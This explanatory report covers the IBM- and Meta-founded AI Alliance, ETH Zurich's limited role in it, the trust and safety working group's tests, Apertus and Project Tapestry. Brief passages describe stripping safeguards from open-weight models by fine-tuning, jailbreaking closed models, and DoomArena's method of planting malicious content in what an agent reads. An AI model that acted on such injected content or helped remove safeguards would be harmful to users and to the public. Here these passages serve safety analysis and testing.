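# ETH Zurich and the AI Alliance of IBM and Meta

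## How the AI Alliance was founded and what it stands for

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities, public research bodies and non-profit groups that promotes open-source artificial intelligence and open science. IBM, the American computing company, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched it on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 other organisations. ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal university of science and technology, was one of these founders, and in 2025 the alliance set aside a board seat for it. By late 2026 the alliance had more than 200 members and had become two American non-profit bodies. The AI Alliance is unrelated to the European AI Alliance, a discussion forum run by the European Commission.

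### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The founders took a side in a debate over how much of their work on foundation models AI developers should give away. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are large models trained on broad data, which other people can then adapt to many tasks. Training sets the values of billions of numbers in the model, called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

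The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights private. Customers send GPT-4 text over the internet and get text back, on OpenAI's terms. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023. Users can run Llama 2 on their own machines, retrain it on their own data and study its inner workings, but they cannot check what it learned from because Meta did not publish the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, code, methods and either its training data or the means to rebuild them, so an outsider with enough hardware could in principle reproduce it. Apertus, the multilingual model that ETH Zurich later built with its sister university EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is fully open.

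Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, reported for Fortune in late 2023 that OpenAI, Google and Amazon did not let researchers fully download their models, and that the firms cited competition and safety. Limiting access for competitive reasons protects the firm, while the safety argument is about protecting everyone else. The developer of a closed model can turn away a customer, watch for abuse or withdraw the model, but these controls are lost with an open-weight model once people have copied the files. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reason mattered more to a given firm.

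Advocates of release answered that openness speeds up innovation and lets outsiders see how the systems work. On launch day, Lazzaro (2023) also described a dispute over the word "open" itself in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*. Critics complained that "open" had become a marketing term, and some accused firms of openwashing, meaning that they called a product open while withholding what openness would require. Meta drew the harshest criticism, and Lazzaro quoted researchers who had called its description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest".

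The timing made all of this more heated. OpenAI had gone through a leadership crisis in November, which Weiss says its competitors watched with glee. Lazzaro noted that negotiators in Brussels were due to hold final talks on the European Union's AI Act the day after the launch, and that the rules for foundation models were the main obstacle.

### The launch and the founding members

Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research laboratory, told Weiss that a very small number of institutions had dominated the past year's conversation about AI. Asked which ones, Gil said only: "You know who." The AI Alliance set itself six objectives in its launch statement:

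- to develop benchmarks (fixed sets of tests with a scoring rule), evaluation standards and tools for responsible AI, including a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools;
- to advance open foundation models, among them multilingual and scientific ones that could help with problems such as climate and education;
- to encourage the software that AI accelerator chips depend on, so that more kinds of hardware become usable;
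- to support the teaching of AI skills and exploratory research, with students and academics taking part;
- to produce educational material for the public and for policymakers on AI's benefits and risks and on what the founders called "precision regulation";
- to start initiatives and hold events that promote open development and show how members use open technology.

A trust and safety working group later took on the work on benchmarks and safety tools. Because the alliance promised to inform policymakers, it had both a political and a technical role from its first day.

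The statement lists 57 organisations, including IBM and Meta, without distinguishing full members from collaborators. A little under half are companies, including chip makers such as AMD, Intel and Cerebras, older computing firms such as Dell and Oracle, and AI start-ups such as Hugging Face and Stability AI. Eighteen are universities, among them Yale, Imperial College London and the University of Tokyo. The public agencies include NASA, the US National Science Foundation and Singapore's A*STAR. The list also includes non-profits such as the Linux Foundation and MLCommons, which runs industry benchmarks, and one hospital group, the Cleveland Clinic. Three of the founders are based in Switzerland: ETH Zurich, EPFL and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

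OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were missing from the AI Alliance. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* also listed Nvidia and Amazon as absent, and ITPro mentioned Google and Microsoft in its headline, *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* Lazzaro linked the absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to their closed approach, which is plausible. It is less clear whether IBM and Meta had invited them. Membership is by invitation, according to the AI Alliance's enquiry form for prospective members.

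The launch statement named no budget for the alliance. Sriram Raghavan, a vice president at IBM Research, told Lazzaro that the members between them already had millions of students and research capacity worth tens of billions of dollars. Gil mentioned about $100 million, which was IBM's own five-year commitment to university AI research.

### What joining meant for a university

Joining the AI Alliance obliged members to do very little. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) gave the fullest account of joining. It described the signing of a letter of intent at a ceremony attended by four of its professors and Alessandro Curioni, the director of IBM's research laboratory in Zurich (TUM, 2023). A letter of intent normally records a wish to cooperate and leaves the commitments for later contracts. TUM expected to start one project with IBM within months and more with other partners afterwards.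 This fits what Raghavan told Lazzaro, that members would start and run projects on their own and others would join as they saw fit.

Under its present, slightly firmer terms, the AI Alliance charges universities no fee but expects each member to put time, talent or other assets into at least one working group or project. This expectation may not have applied in 2023. ETH Zurich may well have signed a letter like Munich's, but no public copy has surfaced.

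ETH Zurich was also quiet on launch day. The launch statement carries nearly fifty quotations from founders, but ETH Zurich is the only one of the eighteen universities listed that nobody spoke for. Marcel Salathé and Pascal Frossard, who directed EPFL's AI Center, spoke for EPFL and its commitment to "open, transparent, and safe development of AI". Martin Vechev, a computer science professor at ETH, is quoted as scientific director of INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria that joined under its own name. The missing quotation is weak evidence, since press offices miss deadlines. Still, ETH Zurich seems not to have published its own statement about joining, while other universities did. Dartmouth College announced its membership on launch day in Dartmouth News' *Dartmouth Joins International AI Alliance* (2023), and Munich followed a day later.

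That December, the same month it joined the alliance, ETH Zurich also launched a separate Swiss initiative for trustworthy AI with EPFL. The initiative was to pool the knowledge of around a dozen Swiss institutions and develop open-source language models. According to ETH Zurich, more than 75 professors had signed up. The computing power was to come from Alps, a new supercomputer in Lugano that, according to ETH Foundation's *ETH AI Center*, would start operating in spring 2024. ETH Zurich therefore did not need IBM or Meta to start an open-model programme.

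### The case for openness

The launch statement and its quotations are mostly expressions of enthusiasm, but they also contain an argument for open development. If developers release their models, more people can use, inspect and improve them. They find more faults, which makes the models safer, and their improvements lead to more useful products, in more places and languages. Because nobody has to ask the developer for permission, a handful of firms cannot decide who benefits from AI. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, summarized most of this argument at the launch, saying that with open development, "more people can access the benefits, build innovative products and work on safety".

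Nearly every step here is an empirical claim, and the founders offered little evidence at the launch. For example, releasing a model lets strangers examine it, but it is uncertain whether enough capable people with the necessary hardware will do so. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed to the record of open-source software, which Howard called the backbone of all leading AI software. That record is impressive but applies only partly to AI models, because nobody can read billions of weights line by line as a programmer can read source code.

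Most of the disagreement is about the safety claim. The alliance is right only if the benefit of outsiders finding and repairing faults outweighs the harm that other outsiders do with the same files. Even after somebody fixes a dangerous flaw in a downloadable model and honest users update, a malicious user can keep the old version. This doesn't show that release does more harm than good, and the misuse of weak models may well be trivial. But the balance probably shifts as models grow more capable, so it is hard to defend a general verdict for or against openness based on the models of 2023.

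It also matters a great deal which kind of openness the alliance means, because misusing a model usually requires only its weights, while auditing it properly also requires the training data and code. An open-weight release therefore carries most of the risk of a fully open one but only part of the benefit, and the argument that openness allows inspection is much stronger for a fully open model like Apertus than for an open-weight one like Llama 2. Raghavan told Lazzaro that the alliance did not yet have a view of what "open" meant, that there were gradations, and that a working group should define the levels and decide what must always be open. Lazzaro suspected that Meta, having failed to meet the old ideals of open source, was now helping to rewrite them.

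The claim about power is also empirical, and the alliance has since revised its case. In April 2026 the AI Alliance conceded that open-weight models had widened access, but that the core decisions about training data, objectives, architecture and evaluation typically stayed with the institutions that made them. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) put it more bluntly: "open weights alone do not make pretraining participatory". Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The alliance was arguing for Project Tapestry, its plan for institutions to train shared models together, so it had a reason to play down what open weights achieve. The concession is still fair, because a university that downloads Llama 2 gains a good deal of independence in how it uses the model but no say in how Meta makes the next one.

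In a June 2026 announcement by the AI Alliance, Yann LeCun, the computer scientist who became its chief science adviser that year, stated the value judgement that no single company or country should determine who can build on AI or benefit from it. Many people who favour closed models would agree, but could still oppose a given release because they expect misuse to do more harm than concentrated control of AI.

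### From working groups to two non-profits

The alliance began without a legal form. Its founders planned working groups run by members, a governing board and a technical oversight committee. Gil told Weiss that the details of governance were still open and might lead to an external non-profit. Incorporation took eighteen months, and on 20 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had become two closely linked bodies, named after paragraphs of the US tax code: the 501(c)(3) lab, a charity for research and education, and the 501(c)(6) association, a trade association for technology, standards and advocacy. A steering committee with representatives of 20 member organisations continued to oversee the projects of both.

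The split affects lobbying and funding. US law limits how much a charity can lobby but sets no such limit for a trade association. The lab charges its members nothing, while the association is funded by dues in four tiers, and companies in the top tier get a seat on the AI Alliance's policy steering committee. In an August 2026 summary of its plans, the AI Alliance also made the association responsible for raising money for open-source projects. The founding announcement called the lab a registered 501(c)(3) organisation, but according to a November 2026 notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs*, the lab's application for tax-exempt status was still pending with the US tax authority.

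Membership grew quickly and then slowed. The alliance had 57 organisations at its launch and more than 180 by June 2025. *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, Stony Brook University's invitation to the alliance's mid-2026 briefing, reported 205 organisations in 29 countries, working on more than 30 projects. The alliance's 2026 campaign aims for 500 contributing organisations, a target it is unlikely to reach soon at the recent pace.

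The boards changed more than the membership did. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, was to co-chair both with a Meta representative whom the alliance did not name. The earliest version of the AI Alliance's "Leadership" page listed Meta's and ETH Zurich's seats as "To be announced". In what seems to be the next version, on the "About" page, those seats were gone. The later listings are undated, but both include LeCun, who joined in April 2026.

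| Listing | 501(c)(3) lab | 501(c)(6) association |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 announcement | Annunziata (IBM) and a Meta representative, co-chairs; Jose Plehn (BrightQuery); Greg Lindahl (Common Crawl); Rebecca Weiss (MLCommons); a representative of ETH Zurich | Annunziata and a Meta representative, co-chairs; Christopher Nguyen (Aitomatic); Sean Hughes (ServiceNow) |
| "About" page, undated | Annunziata, Plehn, Lindahl, Rebecca Weiss, Nguyen | Annunziata, Nguyen, Plehn |
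| 2026, after LeCun joined | Annunziata (chairman), Nguyen, LeCun, Rebecca Weiss, Lindahl, Plehn | Annunziata |
| Late 2026 | Nguyen, LeCun, Rebecca Weiss, Lindahl, Plehn | No names |

Annunziata was still chairman in April 2026 and appears in the third of these listings, a version of the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page from later that year. The most recent version of the page omits Annunziata, without a public explanation, and gives no one else the title of chairman. Neither founding company therefore has a named seat on the lab's board. LeCun, who left Meta after a long career there, sits on the board as chairman of a start-up, AMI Labs. The association is harder to judge, because a blank space under a heading may only mean that the website is not fully updated. IBM and Meta remain in the alliance. The association lists them first among the members it names, and the alliance's lead for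 Europe, Agata Ferretti, works at IBM's laboratory in Zurich and holds a doctorate from ETH Zurich.

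## The trust and safety working group

"Trust and safety" is the AI Alliance's name for evaluating AI systems and reducing their harms. In 2025 the alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group* page listed Joe Spisak of Meta and Dean Wampler of IBM as co-leads. The group meets for half an hour every second Thursday, when members present their work to each other. Both individuals and organisations can apply to join, and the alliance reviews each application.

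No ETH Zurich researcher appears among the group's leads or named authors. Its main survey has eleven named authors: six from IBM Research or Meta, two from the start-up HydroX AI, one from IBM's subsidiary Red Hat, and one each from the universities of Toronto and Trento. The AI Alliance names only Wampler and Jonathan Bnayahu, both of IBM Research, as maintainers of the group's evaluations initiative. Some documents credit the group as a whole, so an ETH Zurich contributor could have gone unnamed. But the same eleven people also compiled a long list of open-source safety tests that omits COMPL-AI, the benchmark suite that ETH Zurich researchers had helped build.

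### The user guide and the member survey

The group writes mainly for people who build applications on models made by others. Its AI Trust and Safety User Guide addresses software engineers, product managers and business leaders. The opening chapter, the AI Alliance's *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, concentrates on "known harms" such as hate speech and leaks of proprietary data. It advises developers to test a model before they use it and to keep checking prompts and replies while the application runs. The group explains that nobody can yet train a model that never produces hate speech, even with filtered training data, so developers have to catch any that the model produces.

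At the end of 2024 the group surveyed the alliance's members. Spisak, Greco and colleagues, in *The State of Open Source AI Trust and Safety*, asked which models and applications the respondents used, why they cared about safety, where they learned about it, which tests and tools they relied on, and what was missing. The main answers were:

- Respondents rated safety at about 8 out of 10 as a concern for their applications, mostly for legal and regulatory reasons and then to keep customers satisfied.
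- Two-thirds had not seen a use of AI that was too risky to deploy.
- Chatbots, coding assistants and summarisation were the most common applications. OpenAI's closed GPT models and Meta's Llama were the most popular models.
- The EU's AI Act was the regulation most on their minds, wherever they were based.
- They did not trust the existing benchmarks. Better safety evaluations topped their wish list, followed by automated red-teaming (software that attacks a model to find its weak points) and better guardrails (filters on what goes into a model and what comes out).

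The summary mentions 100 members, but the survey had 110 responses, and it is unclear whether some organisations answered more than once. About half of the respondents came from enterprises, which made up only 19% of the membership, so the answers describe corporate users better than the alliance as a whole. Spisak and colleagues present the two-thirds figure as running counter to many narratives about AI risk, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that deploys a customer-service chatbot is poorly placed to notice a stranger using the same model to plan a crime. Several respondents said that the survey should have asked about autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

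Research from outside the alliance supports their distrust of benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. Its recommendations include mapping what benchmarks cannot measure.

### The evaluations initiative

In response, the group planned to organise existing tests. The alliance presented the plan at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, in *Announcing the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative (TSEI)*. A taxonomy would classify everything people might want to test, including usefulness and speed as well as safety. Evaluators, small packages of code and data, would carry out the individual tests, and a "reference stack" of standard software would run the evaluators. Leaderboards would show how popular open models scored. An inexperienced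 developer could, for example, look up the tests for a banking application, compare some models and download the tests to run in private.

Much of this was still unfinished in September 2025. The AI Alliance called the taxonomy a "very rough and incomplete draft". It contains well over a hundred benchmarks, but only one of its main branches deals with ethics and safety, and most entries there concern bias, fairness and toxic language. Some descriptions are wrong, apparently because somebody guessed from the abbreviations. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is listed as "general public question answering". WMDP is described as a test of document processing, but the letters stand for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), it has 4,157 expert-written multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and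 chemistry. A developer who wanted to know whether a model could help make a weapon would probably miss WMDP, the most relevant test in the taxonomy.

The group published a leaderboard that ranks benchmarks instead of models. The AI Alliance's *SafetyBAT Leaderboard* combines many benchmarks into an aggregate, measures how closely each one agrees with it, and reports how far that agreement lies above or below the average. This helps developers find a cheaper substitute for an expensive test. High agreement does not show that a test is good, because benchmarks that miss the same problems will agree with each other, and a test for a neglected risk may well rank near the bottom.

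### How a test becomes a score

CrowS-Pairs, one of the taxonomy's entries on bias, works like many standard benchmarks. It contains pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the social group they mention, such as one that calls women bad drivers and one that says the same of men. The developer runs it with the LM Evaluation Harness, a free program central to the AI Alliance's *Evaluation Platform Reference Stack*. The program calculates the probability the model assigns to each sentence. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is more probable, so the ideal is 50%.

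A bank or hospital learns little from such a score about its own application. The group therefore teaches developers to write "unit benchmarks", small tests that each cover one behaviour. Its running example is a healthcare chatbot that has to sort patients' messages into emergencies, requests for prescription refills and everything else. The AI Alliance's *Unit Benchmarks* chapter explains how to build the test for emergencies:

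1. The developer gives a language model 16 sample messages, such as "I have trouble breathing", and asks for at least 100 new ones, each with its correct label.
2. A model acting as a judge rates every pair of message and label from 1 (bad) to 5 (great), and the developer looks into the poor ones.
3. The developer sends the messages to the chatbot and compares its labels with the correct ones. The percentage of matches is the score.

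The AI Alliance's *The Healthcare ChatBot Example Application and Exercises* reports one run of the second step in which 444 of 472 pairs (94%) received the top rating. All 108 pairs about refills received it, but only 168 of the 191 pairs about emergencies (88%) did, partly because the judge doubted that some of the messages described real emergencies.

The 94% is a score for the test questions, which the chatbot has not yet answered. It is probably too high, because the alliance used the same model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, to write the pairs and to judge them. It did so for simplicity, but a model is likely to overlook its own mistakes. The final score also treats all errors alike, so a chatbot that missed 10 of the 191 emergencies would still score about 95%, even though each of those 10 patients might need an ambulance. The alliance warns readers not to use the example in real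 healthcare.

### What was active in 2026

By March 2026 the alliance had moved this work into a broader programme, *AI Safety, Governance, and Education*, alongside one programme for agents and another for open data and models. The broader programme still includes the user guide, along with a catalogue of teaching resources. The evaluations initiative had become three connected projects: one helps developers find tests, another provides the software to run them, and the third is the testing guide with the healthcare chatbot. In June 2026 the alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects* page listed developer testing as the current focus, and the testing guide still had gaps marked "TODO". An earlier project to rank safety priorities for finance and other fields had reached version 0.0.1 in September 2024, but the 2026 list no longer includes it.

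DoomArena, a newer entry, is a framework for testing the security of agents. It wraps around an agent's simulated environment, such as a website, plants malicious content in what the agent reads, and checks whether the attack succeeds. Such testing matters more as companies let agents handle their email and databases. The framework also fits the alliance's stated reason for the programme, that enterprises will not deploy AI applications they do not trust.

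Nearly all of these projects deal with applications that fail their users or that somebody abuses or attacks. Severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons, is only a minor topic. The user guide reproduces the 12 hazard categories of AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, and one of them is "indiscriminate weapons." *AILuminate* (2025) describes a procedure in which testers send a model prompts about each hazard and a set of evaluator models checks the answers before the system receives a grade. This procedure tests the model as released, so it doesn't measure how much help the model could give to someone who had removed its safeguards.

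Neither the 12 hazards nor the 2026 project list includes loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The user guide does not cover loss of control in detail, but it links to the International AI Safety Report, which discusses such risks. By contrast, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has separate sections on assessing dangerous capabilities and on loss of control.

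A working group can reasonably choose a narrow subject, and hate speech and leaked data are real problems for the alliance's members. But the alliance also makes the much broader claim that open development makes AI safer, and the main objection to that claim concerns severe misuse.

### Does releasing the weights make AI safer?

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that this takes minimal cost and effort, and that the developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Centre's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* adds that thousands of versions with safeguards deliberately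 removed are freely available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months. If that is right, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will soon be available to everyone.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which this happened to well-meaning users, and standard tests often failed to detect it. This should worry the working group, because its readers adapt models and depend on such tests.

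Özcan and colleagues concede that, by July 2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. This is some evidence for releasing the models available at the time, but not for releasing stronger ones.

Supporters of release reply that outsiders can study and repair an open model, and they are probably right about ordinary faults. A hospital that finds its chatbot missing emergencies can retrain the model and share the improved version. Researchers can also test repairs that a customer of a closed model could not attempt. WMDP, for example, was built partly for research on "unlearning", which aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities.

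An attacker can keep the unrepaired model, so developers who want to prevent misuse would have to repair the model before release, in a way that survives fine-tuning. The working group knows about this problem, since Spisak and colleagues list a paper on tamper-resistant safeguards among their recommended research. Özcan and colleagues call such methods promising but early-stage. The alliance's claim is therefore strongest for the faults its own working group studies and weakest for deliberate, severe misuse.

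A better defence of release is that withholding a model may achieve little. Users also "jailbreak" closed models, talking them past their safeguards, and a developer gains little by holding back a model when a rival has already published a similar one. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, so the comparison is loose, but the argument about rivals still holds. It cannot justify every release, because the first developer to publish a model with a given dangerous ability has no earlier release to point to.

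Özcan and colleagues therefore want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Government AI safety institutes would lead work on risk thresholds, and models below those thresholds would remain open to everyone. If a riskier model had clear scientific value, researchers could apply to download its weights, much as they now apply for sensitive medical data, and only those who passed vetting would get access. Others might work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could not access the weights. Some models might never be safe enough for any open tier. The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* describes developers and researchers exploring similar compromises.

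Tiered access has drawbacks too. A single leak from a vetted researcher could undo the restriction, so the sandbox is safer. Whoever vets researchers also gains power over who may study AI, and the alliance exists largely to oppose that kind of power. There is still no common standard for deciding which models are safe to release, and voluntary promises have been a poor substitute. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta, whose employee co-led the working group, released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

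These drawbacks would hardly matter for most models, which would stay open anyway. The case for tiers seems strong for the most capable models, provided the tests measure what a model can do after a determined user has fine-tuned it. The working group's members have the models and engineers to build such tests, but none of the projects on its 2026 list is meant to produce them.

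## What ETH Zurich contributed

ETH Zurich does a lot of work on open and trustworthy AI, but very little of it with the AI Alliance. The one clearly joint project is a 2025 roundtable and the resulting report. ETH Zurich also helped build Apertus, which an EPFL professor presented at an alliance workshop. Other ETH Zurich projects, on testing AI systems, resemble the alliance's work but have no documented link to it.

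ETH Zurich co-founded the alliance and later released a fully open model. Membership requires little of a university, so it does not by itself show that the alliance deserves credit for the model or that the alliance tests AI as carefully as ETH Zurich's researchers do.

### The roundtable and its report

ETH Zurich's AI Ethics and Policy Network and the AI Alliance hosted the Roundtable on Open Source AI on 5 June 2025. According to the AI Alliance, there were over 30 participants, including representatives of 17 of its members and experts from governments and international organisations. They discussed whether open models can compete with far better-funded proprietary ones, how open-source AI might change AI governance, and what hinders open-source AI in Europe. The discussion reflected many Europeans' wish to depend less on foreign technology.

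Kijewski, McBride and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible and Strategic Open Source AI Innovation in Europe and Beyond*, summarised the discussion and set out four priorities:

- establishing a shared understanding of open-source AI;
- building a "supportive ecosystem backbone";
- driving informed regulation and agile governance;
- making the most of Europe's strategic strengths.

They recommended actions for these priorities. The actions are meant for Europe, though the report offers them to other regions to adapt, and they depend on long-term cooperation among companies, universities and governments.

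Most of these priorities are broad enough that a company selling closed models could endorse them. At the launch, IBM's Sriram Raghavan had said that a working group should define the levels of openness. Eighteen months later, when 17 member organisations met, the first priority on their list was still to reach "a shared understanding".

The report is weak evidence for anything beyond the participants' views. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so readers can't tell whether a recommendation came from a regulator, a professor or a company with a product to sell. One of the five authors is IBM's Agata Ferretti, who leads the alliance in Europe, so the alliance helped to write the report as well as host the event. The recommendations may still be right, but they are not an independent assessment by ETH Zurich.

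The alliance then invited readers to join a working group on open-source AI governance in Europe, which meets for an hour every three weeks. Its topics include the origin of training data, copyright, payment for the people whose work goes into models, and the safety of AI agents. It is unclear how involved ETH Zurich has been in this group.

### The seat on the board

Two weeks after the roundtable, the AI Alliance reserved a seat on the board of its 501(c)(3) lab for ETH Zurich, the only university with one.

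More than nine months later, on 2 April 2026, the AI Alliance had still not named anyone to fill the seat. The placeholder was gone by 13 June, and the board list of 29 November did not include ETH Zurich either. No public explanation has surfaced from either side. The alliance's board lists never named anyone from ETH Zurich, so the seat is evidence of what the alliance planned in June 2025, not of anything ETH Zurich did.

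### Apertus

ETH Zurich's largest contribution to open AI is Apertus, which it released with its partners in September 2025. Apertus came out of the Swiss AI Initiative, ETH Zurich's joint programme with EPFL. The alliance can hardly have prompted the initiative, because the investment promotion agency GGBA reported it in *EPFL and ETHZ unite to establish the “Swiss AI Initiative”* (2023) on 6 December, one day after the alliance's launch. The two universities also run the initiative themselves. Its *Organization* page lists six voting members on the steering committee, three from each university.

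Imanol Schlag of the ETH AI Center, who co-leads the project, described it in the 2026 talk *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training the larger model took three months on 4,096 of the roughly 11,000 graphics processors in the Alps supercomputer. About 40% of the training text from the web is not in English. The web text covers more than 1,000 languages, but Apertus can converse in only dozens of them.

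The team set itself stricter rules about data than most developers do. It used only public data, mainly from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, and removed personal information and toxic text. It also left out material whose authors had opted out of AI training, which reduced the English data by 8% and the rest by 4%. The loss in volume is small, but the missing pages may well include some of the better writing on the web. The team also took steps to stop the model from memorising its training text, especially copyrighted works.

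After this training, developers usually teach a model how to behave by having people rate its answers. The Apertus team instead had several other open-weight models judge the answers against the Swiss AI Charter, which describes how the team thinks an AI model should behave.

The release includes the weights, the source code, the programs that prepare the training data, saved versions from different stages of training, and a 119-page guide to the process. By April 2026 people had downloaded the weights more than 2.2 million times. Schlag rates Apertus as comparable with Llama 3, which Meta first released in 2024, so Apertus was behind the best models of its day. Version 1.5, with better reasoning and the ability to process images and sound, was then in training.

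In his comparison, Schlag marks down Llama, the model from alliance co-founder Meta, for its partly open licence and missing training data. In the AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, Anthony Annunziata of IBM made a similar complaint about open-weight models in general, so some people at the alliance seem to have moved towards the standard that Apertus meets.

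The documented link between Apertus and the alliance is a talk about the model that Antoine Bosselut of EPFL gave in Paris in May 2026, at the first planning workshop for Project Tapestry. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, the lessons were that a coalition needs a reason to exist beyond producing another model, that it must manage expectations, and that its data and evaluation systems should last for the second and third models.

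As one of the six voting members of the Swiss steering committee, Bosselut could reasonably speak about a joint project. But the published list of 46 attendees, in Paris and online, includes nobody from ETH Zurich. Common Crawl (2026), which sent a researcher, also mentions only Bosselut in connection with Apertus.

### How Project Tapestry trains a shared model

The Apertus team could work with public data on a single supercomputer. Tapestry is for institutions whose data cannot leave the building, such as hospitals, companies and national archives. They exchange model weights instead, in a cycle that the alliance outlined in Paris:

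1. The consortium chooses or trains a base model and sends a copy to every participating institution, called a node.
2. Each node continues to train its copy on its own data and its own computers, which changes the weights.
3. The node sends the changes back for review and keeps the data.
4. The consortium merges the changes from all nodes into a new base model. Suppose one of the billions of weights comes back from one node as 0.56 and from another as 0.52. The simplest method would average them and set the weight to 0.54. Dean Wampler of IBM argued in Paris that averaging is not enough, and that the consortium must also be able to audit each contribution and undo a bad one.
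5. The nodes receive the new base model and the cycle starts again. At any point a node can turn its copy into a model of its own, which it owns and controls.

The last step is meant to ensure that no participant loses the shared model because another changes its business strategy. Christopher Nguyen, whose company Aitomatic helped organise the workshop, called this principle "anti-capture".

Keeping the data local does not guarantee that it stays secret, because changes to the weights can reveal something about the text that caused them. The AI Alliance has assigned this problem to a provisional work group on security and privacy.

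Training on private data would also probably keep a Tapestry model from being fully open in the sense that Apertus is, even if the consortium published everything else. Outsiders can look up what Apertus was trained on, but they could not inspect hospital records used to train a Tapestry model.

### The first results from Tapestry

The AI Alliance completed its first experiments on 1 September 2026. Four sites took part: the Indian language-model developer BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, and two others in Sydney and Virginia. They trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. The alliance also published the unfavorable findings.

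One of these concerns how often the nodes merge their work. With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse, probably because the copies drift apart while they train separately and then fit together less well. But for a model the size of the larger Apertus, which has 70 billion weights at two bytes each, every full exchange would send 140 gigabytes between continents. The experiments were small, so the effect of merging less often could be quite different with many nodes.

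Unequal hardware also caused trouble. The Indian site had more processors and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. This is awkward for a project meant to include institutions with modest computers, since their updates may arrive too late to influence the others. But when one site lost its connection, the others carried on with the last update they had.

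These results show that institutions on different continents can train models together without pooling their data. They do not yet show that the method is worth the extra effort, because the findings the alliance highlights do not include a comparison with a model of the same size trained in one place.

The most important negative result concerns a main selling point of Tapestry, that each country could adapt the shared model to its own values. When the researchers continued training a model on culturally grounded text, its answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. For example, a model might give a typically Indian answer to a multiple-choice question about family duty but still give the same advice as before when somebody describes a quarrel with their parents.

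Earlier research gave reason to expect difficulties. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones on four tasks, using sources including the World Values Survey, a questionnaire run in about 120 countries. The Indian models matched Indian culture no better than the global ones. Some of the Indian models were global models with further training, which is roughly what a Tapestry node would produce.

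In June 2026 the AI Alliance announced progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. After the September result, a claim like that needs evidence from open-ended use, not just surveys. The Apertus team also wants to align its models with Swiss values, but it uses a different method, in which other models judge the answers. Tapestry's result therefore doesn't show that the Swiss approach fails, but the Swiss team would be wise to run the same two kinds of test.

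Neither ETH Zurich nor EPFL is in the Tapestry consortium. The members are BharatGen, Monash University, Stony Brook University in New York, Aitomatic and Flower Labs, a company that makes software for this kind of distributed training. Common Crawl, the privacy non-profit OpenMined and the GSMA, which represents mobile network operators, joined for a second round of experiments planned for September to November 2026. The alliance hopes to train a small base model from scratch by the end of the year. It tentatively plans to attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 or later, if it can find the computing power, data and money.

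### COMPL-AI and the red-teaming network

Two ETH Zurich projects are closer to the alliance's trust and safety work than anything ETH Zurich and the alliance have done together. One is COMPL-AI, a free suite of 27 benchmarks for the EU's AI Act. ETH Zurich released it in October 2024 with INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, a company that grew out of ETH Zurich.

The AI Act sets broad requirements but doesn't specify how to measure them. The COMPL-AI team translated these into technical requirements and matched those with benchmarks, so that developers can test where a model falls short. The team scored models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Meta. In a later round, smaller versions of DeepSeek's models did well at avoiding toxic language but poorly on cybersecurity and bias. A spokesperson for the European Commission welcomed COMPL-AI as "a first step". A good score doesn't prove legal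 compliance, because the tests are based on the team's own interpretation of the Act.

The AI Alliance probably played no part in COMPL-AI. ETH Zurich and INSAIT, both founding members, did not mention the alliance when they announced the suite, and the alliance's working group left COMPL-AI off its list of safety tests.

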